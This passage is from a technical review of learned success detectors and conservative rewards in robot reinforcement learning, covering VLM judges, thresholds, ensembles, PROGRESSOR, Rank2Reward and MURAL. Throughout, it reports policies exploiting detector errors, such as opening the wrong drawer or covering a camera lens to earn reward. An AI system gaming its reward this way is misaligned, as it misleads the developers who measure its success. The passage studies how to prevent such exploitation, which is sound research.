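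Clean labels can also make reward exploitation possible again. In one variant, Żołna and colleagues took all the negatives from expert demonstrations with wrong instructions, so the classifier never trained on the agent's own behaviour. Without the second classifier, success on the hardest task was 53.1% with the full set of demonstrations, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary method. The researchers suggest the agent was exploiting the classifier's errors.

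Xu and Denil's formula for unlabelled states, given earlier, needs a safeguard when the detector is a neural network. The formula estimates the loss on failures by subtraction. A real loss can't be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimate below zero by scoring the success examples ever higher. Xu and Denil therefore stop the estimate from falling much below zero.

They then varied η, the assumed share of successes, for an arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object. The classifier tended to label everything a failure when η was low, including expert demonstrations it had not trained on, and everything a success when η was high. The best policies came from η = 0.5, where it classified both successes and failures correctly. The ordinary method, which labels all the agent's states as failures, gradually stopped classifying the unseen demonstrations as successes as the policy improved.

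Xu and Denil found this value by search and kept it fixed, although they note the true share should rise as the policy improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) later applied the method to recorded data and also used 0.5 throughout. In effect, η sets how optimistically the detector scores the agent's own behaviour.

Lin and colleagues' robot experiments show that favouring missed successes over false ones has limits. Because false successes did more harm, they designed a reward that could never produce one. It is positive only if the camera image exactly matches the goal image. In practice no two images match, so all the positive examples come from goal relabelling, and a gripper a millimetre from the goal counts as a failure. On a real Sawyer arm, training with this reward alone went badly and eventually diverged, which they attribute to the many negative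 rewards, including many missed successes.

They fixed this by relabelling 45% of the training examples as immediate successes and discarding any failure example that the agent's own estimates contradicted. For the Sawyer arm, rewards were +1 and −1 and the discount factor was 0.96, so staying at the goal forever has a return of 25, and failing once before staying there has a return of 23. A failure label is therefore probably wrong if the estimated return is above 24. With both changes, the arm did about as well as one trained on the true distance to the goal. Like AGILE's filter, this check depends on the agent's own estimates, so it could discard a correct failure label if the estimate is too high.

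### What recent visual detectors get wrong

Vision-language models make both errors. The success judge in *VLAW* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B, missed 7 of 22 real successes when it had to answer yes or no. It also accepted so many failures that the team began to require 80% confidence before counting an attempt as a success.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison of such models, tested 22 vision-language models on scoring robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (a perfect result). Its own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. These averages count a score that is too high the same as one that is too low, so they do not separate false successes from missed ones. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

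Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward. The success rates below are from 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate model trained the better policy here, and in simulation accuracy and final performance were strongly correlated, at 0.83. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which is part of the difficulty, so Lee and colleagues made examples of failure. They paired videos with instructions the videos do not fulfil, much as Żołna and colleagues did, and also cut videos short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

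A success test can be accurate on average and still accept a kind of failure that the policy will learn to produce. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer while the upper one was slightly open. Some attempts opened the upper drawer instead. On one set of attempts, the success test of Robometer, a reward model for robots, accepted 89% of these wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the real successes, so its J for telling the two drawers apart is −0.16.

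The usual accuracy measure can be high even when a model barely distinguishes one kind of failure from success. It is the probability that a random success outscores a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored 0.85 overall but only 0.54 against wrong-drawer failures. These were only about 17% of all failures, and most of the others were fumbled attempts that are easy to reject.

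Luo and colleagues then trained policies on two learned rewards and on the true outcome. They also ran some of the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each reward.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
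| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True outcome | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The success rate rose with every reward. In simulation, Robometer's policies ended just 3.7 points below those trained on the true outcome, with an uncertainty range for the gap that reaches zero. The main drawback, which a developer watching only the success rate would have missed, was that the arm opened the wrong drawer much more often. That is a nuisance with kitchen drawers but could be dangerous with medicines.

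This happened even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes. Robometer gave them an average of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts together. Training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by the exponential of its reward, as in the closed form described earlier, so behaviours that score well above average become more common and fumbled attempts become rarer. Luo and colleagues used a version of this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of blocks would lead an arm to stack the wrong block. In the arrangement they picked, the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell to zero.

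To test the cause directly, they also re-rendered the scene after each attempt with the other drawers back in their starting positions and gave those images to the same Robometer model. Success then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9, so the extra failures came from the reward for moving the wrong drawer.

False successes still do more harm than missed ones when the reward comes from a general-purpose visual judge, because a policy can find and repeat the judge's mistakes. The difference is smaller for some specialised detectors. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared the success that each reward model reported with the true success of the policies trained on it. With GPT-5 and Gemini as judges, failed training runs mostly ended in reward exploitation, where reported success was high and true success low. With the paper's own specialised model, both were more often low.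 That model usually scored the robot's failures correctly, but learning sometimes stalled because the rewards were too flat or noisy to guide the policy. Missed successes also do measurable harm in language-model training, where *TinyV* (2025) reports faster learning and better final results after reducing them.

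## How do conservative rewards block false successes, and how much do they slow learning?

A conservative reward is a learned reward lowered wherever the success detector is uncertain. It can stop an agent from earning reward by covering the camera, but it may also remove the hints that lead the agent to the real goal. If the agent keeps practising, it could in principle correct a reward that is too low. Researchers have mostly measured how well such rewards prevent exploitation and how well the trained policy performs, and seldom how much longer training takes.

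### Confidence thresholds

The simplest conservative reward ignores every score below a cutoff. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, used one with a detector that learns a new task from five success examples. The detector first trains on many other tasks, with examples of both success and failure, so that a small update is enough to adapt it. If its output is p and the threshold is c, then

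reward = p if p is above c, and 0 otherwise.

Xie and colleagues chose c by cross-validation on a separate set of tasks. They found that using p directly worked reasonably well, but that the network's probabilities were not always accurate.

With c = 0.9, States A, B and C from the earlier example all earn 0. This gives the arm no incentive to cover the lens, but also none to push the door flat against the next cabinet. The threshold also does not depend on how unfamiliar a state is, so a false success that scores 0.95 still earns 0.95.

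In a navigation task, agents trained with this reward reached the right object in 77.8% of trials, compared with 44.0% for the better of two rewards based on image similarity. In a simulated rope-shaping task, the median distance from the goal shape was 0.27, compared with 0.16 for policies trained on the true distance. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the policy still earned a high learned reward, so Xie and colleagues concluded that it was exploiting the detector's errors. Cross-validation doesn't guard against this because it tests the detector only on ordinary images. These experiments don't show how much exploitation the detector's threshold prevented or how much it slowed learning, because they didn't compare the detector with and without it.

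### How a threshold can stall learning

In a hypothetical corridor of ten cells, the agent starts in cell 1, all the success examples show cell 10, and each attempt lasts nine moves, left or right. The detector scores cell 1 at 0.05 and adds 0.05 for each further cell, up to 0.45 in cell 9. Cell 10 scores 0.95. If the reward is the score itself, moving right always gives a higher reward than moving left, and the agent can learn the route one cell at a time.

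With a threshold of 0.9, cells 1 to 9 all earn 0, so training does not favour an attempt that reaches cell 9 over one that never leaves cell 1. This is stalled learning, in which the policy stops improving because useful and useless states earn the same reward. An agent that moves at random reaches cell 10 only if all nine moves are to the right, which happens once in 512 attempts on average. In a corridor of 20 cells, with 19 moves per attempt, it reaches the last cell once in 524,288 attempts.

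Subtracting uncertainty can be even worse than the threshold, which only left the agent indifferent to cell 5. Suppose the agent knows cell 4 well, with an uncertainty of 0.02, but has never entered cell 5, where the uncertainty is 0.10. The estimate rises from 0.20 in cell 4 to 0.25 in cell 5, but the pessimistic score falls from 0.18 to 0.15, so the penalty discourages the agent from entering cell 5.

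The threshold helps when the detector makes a mistake partway down the corridor. If a poster in cell 4 resembles the far end of the corridor and scores 0.7, an agent without a threshold may stay there because the next five cells all give lower rewards. The threshold removes this false reward, but it also removes the correct hints from the other cells.

### What thresholds did in experiments

Huang and colleagues, whose tests of noisy visual rewards appeared earlier, provide the clearest comparison with and without a threshold. They scored a set of behaviours that fulfilled their instructions, then set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, would pass. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it passed the threshold and nothing for repeating the behaviour. This method limits missed successes only for behaviours like those in the set, so it could still miss a new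 kind of success such as State C.

They also tried a frequency penalty. For example, if the detector had marked an instruction as fulfilled in 30% of the previous policy's steps, the reward for that instruction fell from 1 to 0.7. The table gives scores for Pixl2R, one of their two reward models, and higher scores are better. Every agent also received the true reward for reaching the final goal.

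| Reward added to the true reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Grid world | 2D Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Learned reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Learned reward with threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Learned reward with threshold and frequency penalty | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Learned reward with threshold, frequency penalty and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

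The threshold more than doubled the score in the grid world and made no clear difference in Montezuma's Revenge. In the Minecraft game it helped a little, but the agent still did much worse than one with no learned reward. These scores measure only the net effect of removing false rewards and losing useful hints, not how much each one mattered.

The frequency penalty lowered the Minecraft score, which Huang and colleagues attribute to features of that game. One likely weakness is that the penalty also reduces the reward for frequent real successes.

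In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward helped most when it was conservative and combined with an exploration bonus. Huang and colleagues explain that the threshold made rewards rare but more reliable, and that the bonus kept the agent exploring between them. Without the threshold and frequency penalty, the learned reward and the bonus together scored 0.176, about the same as the bonus alone. But in the other two games, the full combination was either about as good as the bonus alone or much worse.

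*VLAW* tested its 80% threshold on 40 hand-labelled robot attempts and found far fewer false successes than with plain yes-or-no answers. This comparison does not measure how the threshold affected the speed of learning.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A penalty can instead depend on how much several models disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty rather than subtracting it:

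score = estimated value / (1 + λ · uncertainty).

The estimated value is the average of five estimates of an action's return. The uncertainty is half the standard deviation of those estimates plus half the standard deviation of rewards from three simulated human annotators. The constant λ sets the strength of the discount and is 2 in the main experiments.

Applying this formula to the earlier example lowers B and C from 0.50 to 0.33 and A from 0.30 to 0.29. The arm would still leave A for the uncertain states unless λ were above about 3.1.

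Division also turns the penalty into a bonus when an action's estimated value is negative. For example, if the estimated value is −2 and λ · uncertainty is 1, the score rises to −1. Singha's proof that the score stays non-negative assumes that the estimated value is not negative. An arm rewarded with log p, which is never positive, would constantly break this assumption.

The main tests used small grid worlds where reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, each step subtracted 0.1, and "trap" cells gave a misleading reward of 4. On a 6 × 6 grid, the new method reduced trap visits from 16.2 with ordinary learning to about zero. On a 10 × 10 grid, it reduced them from about 4,290 to 274, or by 93.6%, although in another comparison on a grid of the same size it made 10 visits.

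The simulated annotators made the traps easier to identify because one of them gave rewards that were five times as variable at the traps as elsewhere. Disagreement between annotators therefore marked the states the agent needed to avoid. A success detector usually provides no such signal. When Singha removed the annotators' disagreement from the formula, the agent still made only about 4 trap visits, compared with 16.2 for ordinary learning. This result is probably a better guide to what an ensemble can do alone.

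The discount delayed learning. The agent's reward stayed low until about episode 400 of 500, when the agent began to converge on the goal. Singha calls this a "verification delay". The experiment didn't include an agent trained on the correct reward for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from the discount. Values of λ above 10 reduced exploration and lowered the final return.

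It is also unclear how often the trained agent reached the goal. Its true return was −4.0, what an agent earns by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap. But its observed reward was 9.1, about what it would earn by going straight to the goal. The reduction in trap visits is therefore better evidence that the agent avoided the traps than that it learned the task.

### Taking the lowest score

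Another way to use an ensemble is to reward the agent with the lowest score from any member. Suppose five detectors score State B at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, but the agent receives 0.1. On a familiar view like State A, the five scores might run from 0.28 to 0.32, so taking the minimum barely lowers the reward.

The penalty grows with the number of detectors. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.54 and the lowest of a hundred 2.51. Adding detectors to get a more reliable estimate therefore also makes the agent more pessimistic. In the corridor, detectors that disagree about unvisited cells could stall the agent much as a threshold does.

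Taking the minimum offers no protection when every detector makes the same mistake. Singha saw a similar problem with EDAC, which uses disagreement in an ensemble to restrain its value estimates. EDAC's reward signal rose sharply at several points, which Singha attributes to the ensemble agreeing too early on distorted rewards. The new method had 92% fewer such episodes of exploitation. This comparison doesn't test the minimum on its own, and it measures spikes in reward rather than how quickly the agents learned.

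### Lowering scores for the agent's own states

An agent can also learn from a model of progress. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, trained a model on expert videos to estimate how far along a task is, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. It outputs an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, and the reward is

reward = μ − 0.4 · H, where H = ½ log(2πeσ²).

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is. Each time σ doubles, the reward falls by about 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance from start to goal.

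This penalty may not be enough, because a model trained only on expert videos can be wrong with high confidence about a beginner's clumsy movements. Ayalew and colleagues therefore add a correction called push-back.

1. The agent practises and stores the images it sees.
2. The model estimates the progress shown in recent images.
3. Training moves each estimate towards 90% of its current value.
4. The model also continues to train on the expert videos, so that their scores stay high.

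If nothing opposed these updates, ten full rounds would reduce an estimate to 35% of its original value. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses a similar push-back to prevent false successes in unexplored states that look familiar.

Ayalew and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs of 1.5 million steps per task. Push-back clearly improved results on difficult tasks such as opening a door and hammering. A conservative reward can therefore speed up learning, because an agent also loses time pursuing false rewards. When the task was to move the gripper to a target, however, the agent reached a high success rate within the first 10% of training, and then its return declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back penalised the agent too heavily once its behaviour closely resembled the expert's.

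### Do the penalties fade?

Uncertainty usually shrinks as data accumulate, so a conservative reward might slow the agent only at first. State C, where the door really is open, shows what this would require. Suppose the detector starts as if it had seen one success and one failure there. After n visits with s success labels, its estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The table shows this estimate minus its standard deviation.

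| Visits to State C | Correct labels | Every visit labelled a failure | Detector not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

If visits to State C are labelled correctly, one visit raises its score above State A's 0.28, and nine would raise the estimate itself above a 0.9 threshold. If the visits are labelled as failures, as in the VICE loop, C's score falls towards zero. If nobody retrains the detector, the score never changes.

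Correct labels also have no effect until the agent visits C. C starts at 0.21, below A, so a pessimistic agent would reach it only by accident.

In Singha's grid world, the five value estimates tended to agree more as the agent gained experience, but the simulated annotators still disagreed about the traps. Singha credits the annotators' disagreement with keeping the agent from returning to the traps. A penalty based only on disagreement among the value estimates could have faded while the reward was still false.

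In *PROGRESSOR*, the score can stay low even after the model is no longer uncertain. Each push-back update trains the model towards a lower estimate with a small standard deviation, so it learns to be confident in the lower score. Neither target depends on whether the agent succeeded. Ayalew and colleagues suggest letting the 90% factor change during training. This might help, but someone would still have to decide when the agent's behaviour was good enough to stop lowering its score.

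### Can another signal supply direction?

A designer could keep the conservative reward and add a separate signal that guides the agent towards the goal. Researchers call this reward shaping. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, learn such a signal from videos of the whole task. They train a model to tell which of two frames came later and convert its output into a progress score between 0 and 1. A separate classifier, D, distinguishes the expert's frames from the agent's. The full reward is

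reward = log(progress) + α · log(D / (1 − D)),

where α sets the weight of the classifier. If D cannot tell the agent's frame from the expert's, its output is 0.5 and the second term is zero. If it gives the frame only a 1% chance of being the expert's, the second term is about −4.6α. In the corridor, the progress score would rise from cell to cell, while the classifier would penalise anything that looked unlike the demonstration.

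Yang and colleagues trained a real robot arm with this reward and with a classifier reward that had no progress score.

| Task | With progress score | Classifier only |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching: final distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing: final distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing around an obstacle: steps to learn | 4,391 | failed |
| Opening a drawer: steps to learn | 6,079 | failed |
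| Sweeping: objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing: steps to learn | 79 | failed |

Both rewards worked fairly well for reaching and pushing, but only the one with a progress score reliably taught the harder tasks. The classifier part differed slightly between the two rewards, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. In simulation, Yang and colleagues also tested a classifier reward of the same form as their own. Adding the progress score made a clear difference in four of the tasks, including hammering and opening a drawer, but little difference in reaching, pushing or opening a door.

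These results show that direction can keep an agent learning when it might stall on a classifier reward, but not how much the classifier itself slows learning. Yang and colleagues plotted learning curves for the progress score alone but did not quantify the slowdown.

The progress score can also mislead the agent. In a simple maze, it gave high values to places the expert had never visited, and an agent that always moved to the highest nearby score might not have reached the goal. Yang and colleagues used the classifier to lower these false scores as the agent practised.

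A designer can also pay the agent for changes in progress instead of paying for the current level at every step. If Φ(s) is the progress score of state s, the extra reward for moving to the next state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole attempt, the discounted rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state),

where T is the number of steps. If Φ is set to zero at the end of every attempt, the total depends only on where the agent started, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best. In the corridor, the agent would earn something for each step forward but gain nothing by waiting beside the poster. This protects against errors in the progress score, but not against a false success that passes the detector's threshold.

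Learning progress scores from videos also requires someone to demonstrate the whole task, not just supply examples of success. The classifier in *Rank2Reward* penalises successes that look different from the demonstrations. If every video ends with the door at 45 degrees, an arm that pushes it flat against the next cabinet may lose reward even though the door is open. Methods based on normalized maximum likelihood try to guide the agent using success examples alone.

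## Can one classifier encourage exploration and also guide the agent to the goal?

In MURAL, Li and colleagues use one classifier both to encourage exploration and to guide the agent to the goal. It gives unfamiliar states a moderate score, so the agent has a reason to try them, and a higher score if they resemble the success examples. MURAL keeps the VICE loop, including the rule that every visited state counts as a failure, and mainly changes how the classifier turns its data into a probability. In simulation, MURAL learned difficult tasks that VICE got stuck on, but the experiments did not measure whether it prevents false successes.

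### Why an ordinary classifier stops guiding the agent

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze. Its corridor zigzags from the top left, where the agent starts, to the bottom right, where the success examples are. The classifier receives only the agent's two coordinates.

Until the agent reaches the goal, the visited positions and the success examples don't overlap, so a neural network can separate them perfectly. If training continues to convergence, the scores approach 0 at every visited position and 1 at the examples, and the data don't determine where the boundary between them falls. A visited position near the end of the corridor then gets no more reward than the starting point, and learning stalls. Taking the logarithm magnifies the differences between tiny scores, but those differences may not reflect progress towards the goal. Generative adversarial networks have the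 same problem, since a perfect discriminator gives the generator nothing to learn from.

Developers usually respond by making the classifier less confident. Weight decay penalises large network weights, early stopping ends training before the scores become extreme, and mixup trains the network on blends of its examples. All three make the scores rise more smoothly towards the success examples.

In the maze, the smoother scores mislead the agent. One stretch of corridor is just across the final wall from the goal, so its coordinates are close to those of the success examples and its score is high. To reach the goal from there, the agent would first have to move away from it, through positions with lower scores. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), an article based on the MURAL paper, explains that the agent gets stuck there and never explores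 beyond the wall.

### Conditional normalized maximum likelihood

Conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) refits the classifier for each state it scores, whereas developers normally fit a classifier once and use it to score every state.

1. Add s to the training data as a success, refit the classifier, and record the probability of success it now gives to s. Call this a.
2. Start again from the original data, add s as a failure, refit, and record the probability of failure. Call this b.
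3. The score is a / (a + b).

Each refit favours the label just added, by an amount that depends on the rest of the data. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues work through the two extreme cases. If the agent has seen a state many times, one extra success label can't outweigh all the failure labels, so a is about 0, b is about 1 and the score is 0 / (0 + 1) = 0. If a state is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label perfectly, so a and b are both 1 and the score is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

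### Scores from counts

The formula becomes simple in the tabular case, where the classifier has a separate parameter for each state and so learns nothing about one state from another. Let G be the number of times a state s appears among the success examples and N the number of times the agent has visited it. Maximum likelihood then sets each probability to the observed fraction.

1. With one extra success, a = (G + 1) / (N + G + 1).
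2. With one extra failure, b = (N + 1) / (N + G + 1).
3. Their sum is (N + G + 2) / (N + G + 1), so the score is

a / (a + b) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

For a state not among the examples, G = 0 and the score is 1/(N + 2). This is close to the count-based bonus 1/N and shrinks at the same rate. The last column of the table gives a measure of uncertainty, explained below.

| State | G | N | Score | Uncertainty |
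|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Not a goal, one visit | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Not a goal, ten visits | 0 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Goal, never visited | 10 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Goal, ten visits | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Goal, 88 visits | 10 | 88 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The goal starts with a high score but loses some of it on every visit, because the VICE loop labels each visit a failure. Once the visits outnumber the success examples, the goal scores below a state the agent has never seen. After 88 visits, the goal scores slightly below a non-goal state visited seven times. In the tabular case, an agent that has learned the task eventually has an incentive to leave the goal and look elsewhere.

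The score also depends on how many examples the person supplied for each state. If nine photographs show the door at 45 degrees and one shows it at 50, the 45-degree view starts with a higher score, even though the door counts as open in both. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) notes more generally that success examples alone cannot determine how likely each state is to be a success, because nobody knows how often the person visited each one. An algorithm must either make an assumption about how the person produced the examples or plan for the worst case.

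### The uncertainty that the score leaves out

CNML's theoretical justification comes from worst-case analysis. Regret compares a prediction with that of a model refitted with the correct label. It is the log-probability that the refitted model gives to the correct label, minus the log-probability in the original prediction. CNML makes the worst possible regret as small as it can be. Its regret is the same whichever label is correct:

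log a − log(a / (a + b)) = log(a + b).

*Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Fu and Levine, 2021) interprets this quantity as a measure of uncertainty. In the tabular case it equals log(1 + 1/(N + G + 1)), which gives the last column of the table. It depends only on the amount of data about a state, not on the labels.

An unseen state and a goal with ten examples and ten visits both score 0.50, but their uncertainties are 0.69 and 0.05. MURAL computes a and b but rewards the agent only with a / (a + b), so the reward does not distinguish the two states. A designer could add the uncertainty, log(a + b), as a separate bonus or penalty, but would then have to choose its sign and size.

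### What balanced sampling changes

The count formula assumes that the classifier trains on every visit and every success example. MURAL instead samples equal numbers of success examples and visited states. In the reported settings, each round's dataset has 2,048 states, about 1,024 of each kind. Li and colleagues supplied 150 success examples per task, so each one appears several times.

Suppose the goal is a single cell of a grid, all the examples show that cell, and the agent spends 10% of its time there. The sample contains about 1,024 successes and 102 failures at the goal, so the goal's score is 1,025/1,128, or about 0.91. Even if the agent spends all its time there, the score falls only to 0.50. Balanced sampling therefore keeps a mastered goal from scoring below an unseen state, although the two may tie.

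This protection is weaker if success can take several forms. If the examples are spread evenly over ten cells and the agent spends half its time in one of them, the sample has about 102 successes and 512 failures for that cell, so its score is about 0.17. Most agents settle on one way of doing a task, so this case may be common.

Balanced sampling also keeps the novelty bonus from fading. Under the original formula, a non-goal state with 100 visits would score about 0.01. If the agent has recorded 100,000 visits in total, a uniform sample of 1,024 visits contains that state about once, and the score is about 0.33. The bonus now depends on the state's share of all visits, so it can stay high as long as the agent spends most of its time elsewhere.

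### How similarity between states gives direction

In the tabular case, CNML encourages the agent to explore but does not guide it towards the goal, because every unseen state scores 0.5. A neural network provides that guidance by generalising. It gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a label added to one state also affects the scores of similar states.

Suppose the door is at 35 degrees, an angle the arm has never reached. This state is similar to the success examples at 45 degrees, so the network fits a success label more easily than a failure label. If a = 0.95 and b = 0.60, the score is 0.95/1.55, or about 0.61. A new state at 16 degrees is similar to thousands of recorded failures. If a = 0.20 and b = 0.99, the score is about 0.17. The arm therefore gets more reward as it opens the door further, even before it has succeeded.

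Li and colleagues found a gradient of this kind in a task where a simulated arm had to pick up and raise a ball. They plotted the reward for different positions of the ball at several heights. MURAL's reward rose smoothly towards the goal position, including in places the ball had never been, while the ordinary classifier's reward had a sharp boundary.

The same smoothness caused the regularised classifier's error in the maze. With CNML, the agent can move on from the wall because each visit there adds failure labels, which lower the score. Positions further along the corridor are still unfamiliar, so they score higher.

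However, generalisation doesn't distinguish real successes from other unfamiliar states. State B, where the gripper covers the lens, and State C, where the door lies flat against the next cabinet, both start with scores near 0.5 if neither resembles anything in the data. MURAL therefore encourages the arm to try State C, but the labelling rule then lowers both scores alike.

### Making CNML fast enough

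CNML needs two refits for every state it scores, which is far too slow for reinforcement learning. *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020) had already made CNML practical for deep networks by approximating the range of plausible network weights. But according to Robohub, this method often scaled poorly on the tasks MURAL was meant for.

Li and colleagues use meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to many small tasks. Each refit repeats mostly the same work, so they train starting weights from which a single update produces a classifier close to the refitted one.

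1. Sample states the agent has visited and make two tasks from each, one with the state added as a success and one with it added as a failure.
2. For each task, update the starting weights by one step of gradient descent, the usual method of reducing a network's error.
3. Measure how well the updated network fits that task's data, and adjust the starting weights so that one step works better next time.
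4. To score a new state, take one step from the starting weights with each label, then calculate a / (a + b) as before.

A single state added to a large dataset appears in few training batches. With 2,048 examples in batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain it. MURAL therefore includes the state in every batch and reduces its weight to compensate. It also gives less weight to training examples that are far from the added state. The weight is 1 for an identical state and falls to 0.1 at a distance tuned for each task.

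The table shows how long each method took on the door task using one graphics processor. A training round covers 1,000 steps of practice. The researchers extrapolated the time for full refitting from the time per state.

| | Ordinary classifier | CNML with full refitting | MURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one state | 0.0004 s | 20.7 s | 0.0094 s |
| One training round | 20 s | 5 h 45 min | 39 s |

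Across all the tasks, MURAL scored states 1,600 to 2,300 times as fast as full refitting, but a training round took about 1.4 to 2 times as long as with an ordinary classifier.

One step gives only an approximation. In the zigzag maze, the first step produced most of the change in the scores, and further steps brought them closer to the exact values. Li and colleagues found that one step was enough for good performance.

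### The seven tasks

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, with five random seeds each.

| Task | What the classifier receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag maze and spiral maze | The agent's two coordinates | Within 0.5 of the goal, measured along the maze |
| Pushing a puck with a robot arm | Positions of the gripper and puck | Puck within 0.05 of its target |
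| Picking up a ball with a robot arm | Positions of the gripper and ball, and how tightly the gripper is closed | Ball within 0.06 of its target |
| Opening a door with a robot arm | Position of the gripper and angle of the door | Door within about 2 degrees of 45 |
| Walking through a maze on four legs | Positions of the body and joints | Within 5 of the goal, measured along the maze |
| Moving an object with a robot hand | Position of the object | Object within 0.06 of its target |

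They compared MURAL with methods that isolate different parts of the problem:

- VICE, with an ordinary classifier that they tuned separately for each task, including its weight decay and mixup.
- VICE with a novelty bonus, based on exact visit counts in the two point mazes and on random network distillation in the robot-arm and hand tasks.
- Dynamical distance learning, which estimates how many steps separate a state from the goal and received the exact goal state.
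- Two exploration methods that know nothing about the task.
- Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward only at the goal, or with a reward based on straight-line distance.

MURAL had better learning curves than the earlier methods on all seven tasks, and it roughly matched or beat the straight-line reward. Some of the other methods appeared to make progress when measured by distance to the goal, but their low success rates showed that they were often stuck.

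MURAL performed much worse when the researchers removed the meta-training and took a single gradient step from ordinary weights, so its advantage depends on a reasonable approximation to CNML.

In another test, they trained the CNML classifier only on visited states, so that it acted as a novelty bonus, and added its score to the reward from an ordinary classifier. This also did poorly, which suggests that having the success examples and the novelty estimate in the same model matters. But the ordinary classifier's reward could still collapse, and a bonus would not repair it, so the test doesn't show that one classifier is better than a novelty bonus combined with a reliable guide, such as the progress score in *Rank2Reward*.

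In the remaining test, the researchers divided the zigzag maze into a 16 × 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring cells no longer had similar coordinates. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, while VICE did much worse. This agrees with the count formula, under which exploration continues without any generalisation. MURAL learned better in the original maze, so similarity between states helped there.

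Li and colleagues also compared where the agents went. VICE stayed in a small area near a misleading peak. MURAL explored much more widely, but it visited only about 70% of the state space by the end of training and favoured states that brought it closer to the goal. They attribute this to the success examples. An agent that searched without direction could also leave some states unvisited if it found the goal early by chance, but that explanation is less likely because the pure exploration methods performed poorly.

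### Rewards that the examples did not show

One experiment resembles State C because the success examples did not cover every kind of success. The agent started in the middle of a two-sided maze and received five examples, all on the far left. The right side had five reward regions closer to the start, but no examples came from them.

VICE headed for the examples and got stuck near the bottom left corner. MURAL also moved left at first, but it kept exploring in both directions and found the rewards on the right. It then focused on that side because those rewards were easier to reach. An agent with only the sparse reward usually found nothing.

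This shows that MURAL can reach successes its examples leave out. But Li and colleagues describe a setting in which the agent can query the true reward by interacting with the maze, and the agent's change of direction implies that it received this reward on the right. The reward would have identified those regions as successes. If the classifier had been its only reward, the agent would have added failure labels there and eventually moved on. The experiment therefore supports using MURAL to reach State C, but not to recognise it.

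### What the experiments did not test

MURAL's experiments provide little evidence about reward exploitation. In the door task, the classifier received the door's angle directly, so the arm could not raise its score by covering a camera lens. The other tasks also gave the classifier exact positions. The original VICE experiments used camera images, which make such tricks possible, so they would have been a harder test.

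Li and colleagues reported success rates and distances to the goal, but not how often the classifier gave a high score to a failure or whether its score kept rising after true performance stopped improving. A high success rate suggests that false successes were not a serious problem in these tasks, though it doesn't show whether CNML prevented them or the simple inputs made them unlikely.

They also did not report whether the goal's score fell as the agent became successful, which could happen when success takes several forms.

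MURAL could also have difficulty with camera images. It weights its training examples by straight-line distance between states, which is sensible for coordinates. But two images of the same open door can differ in almost every pixel if the lighting changes, so the method would probably need a learned measure of similarity for images. All the tests were in simulation, and Li and colleagues name real-world problems as the next step.

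### The same estimator as a source of caution

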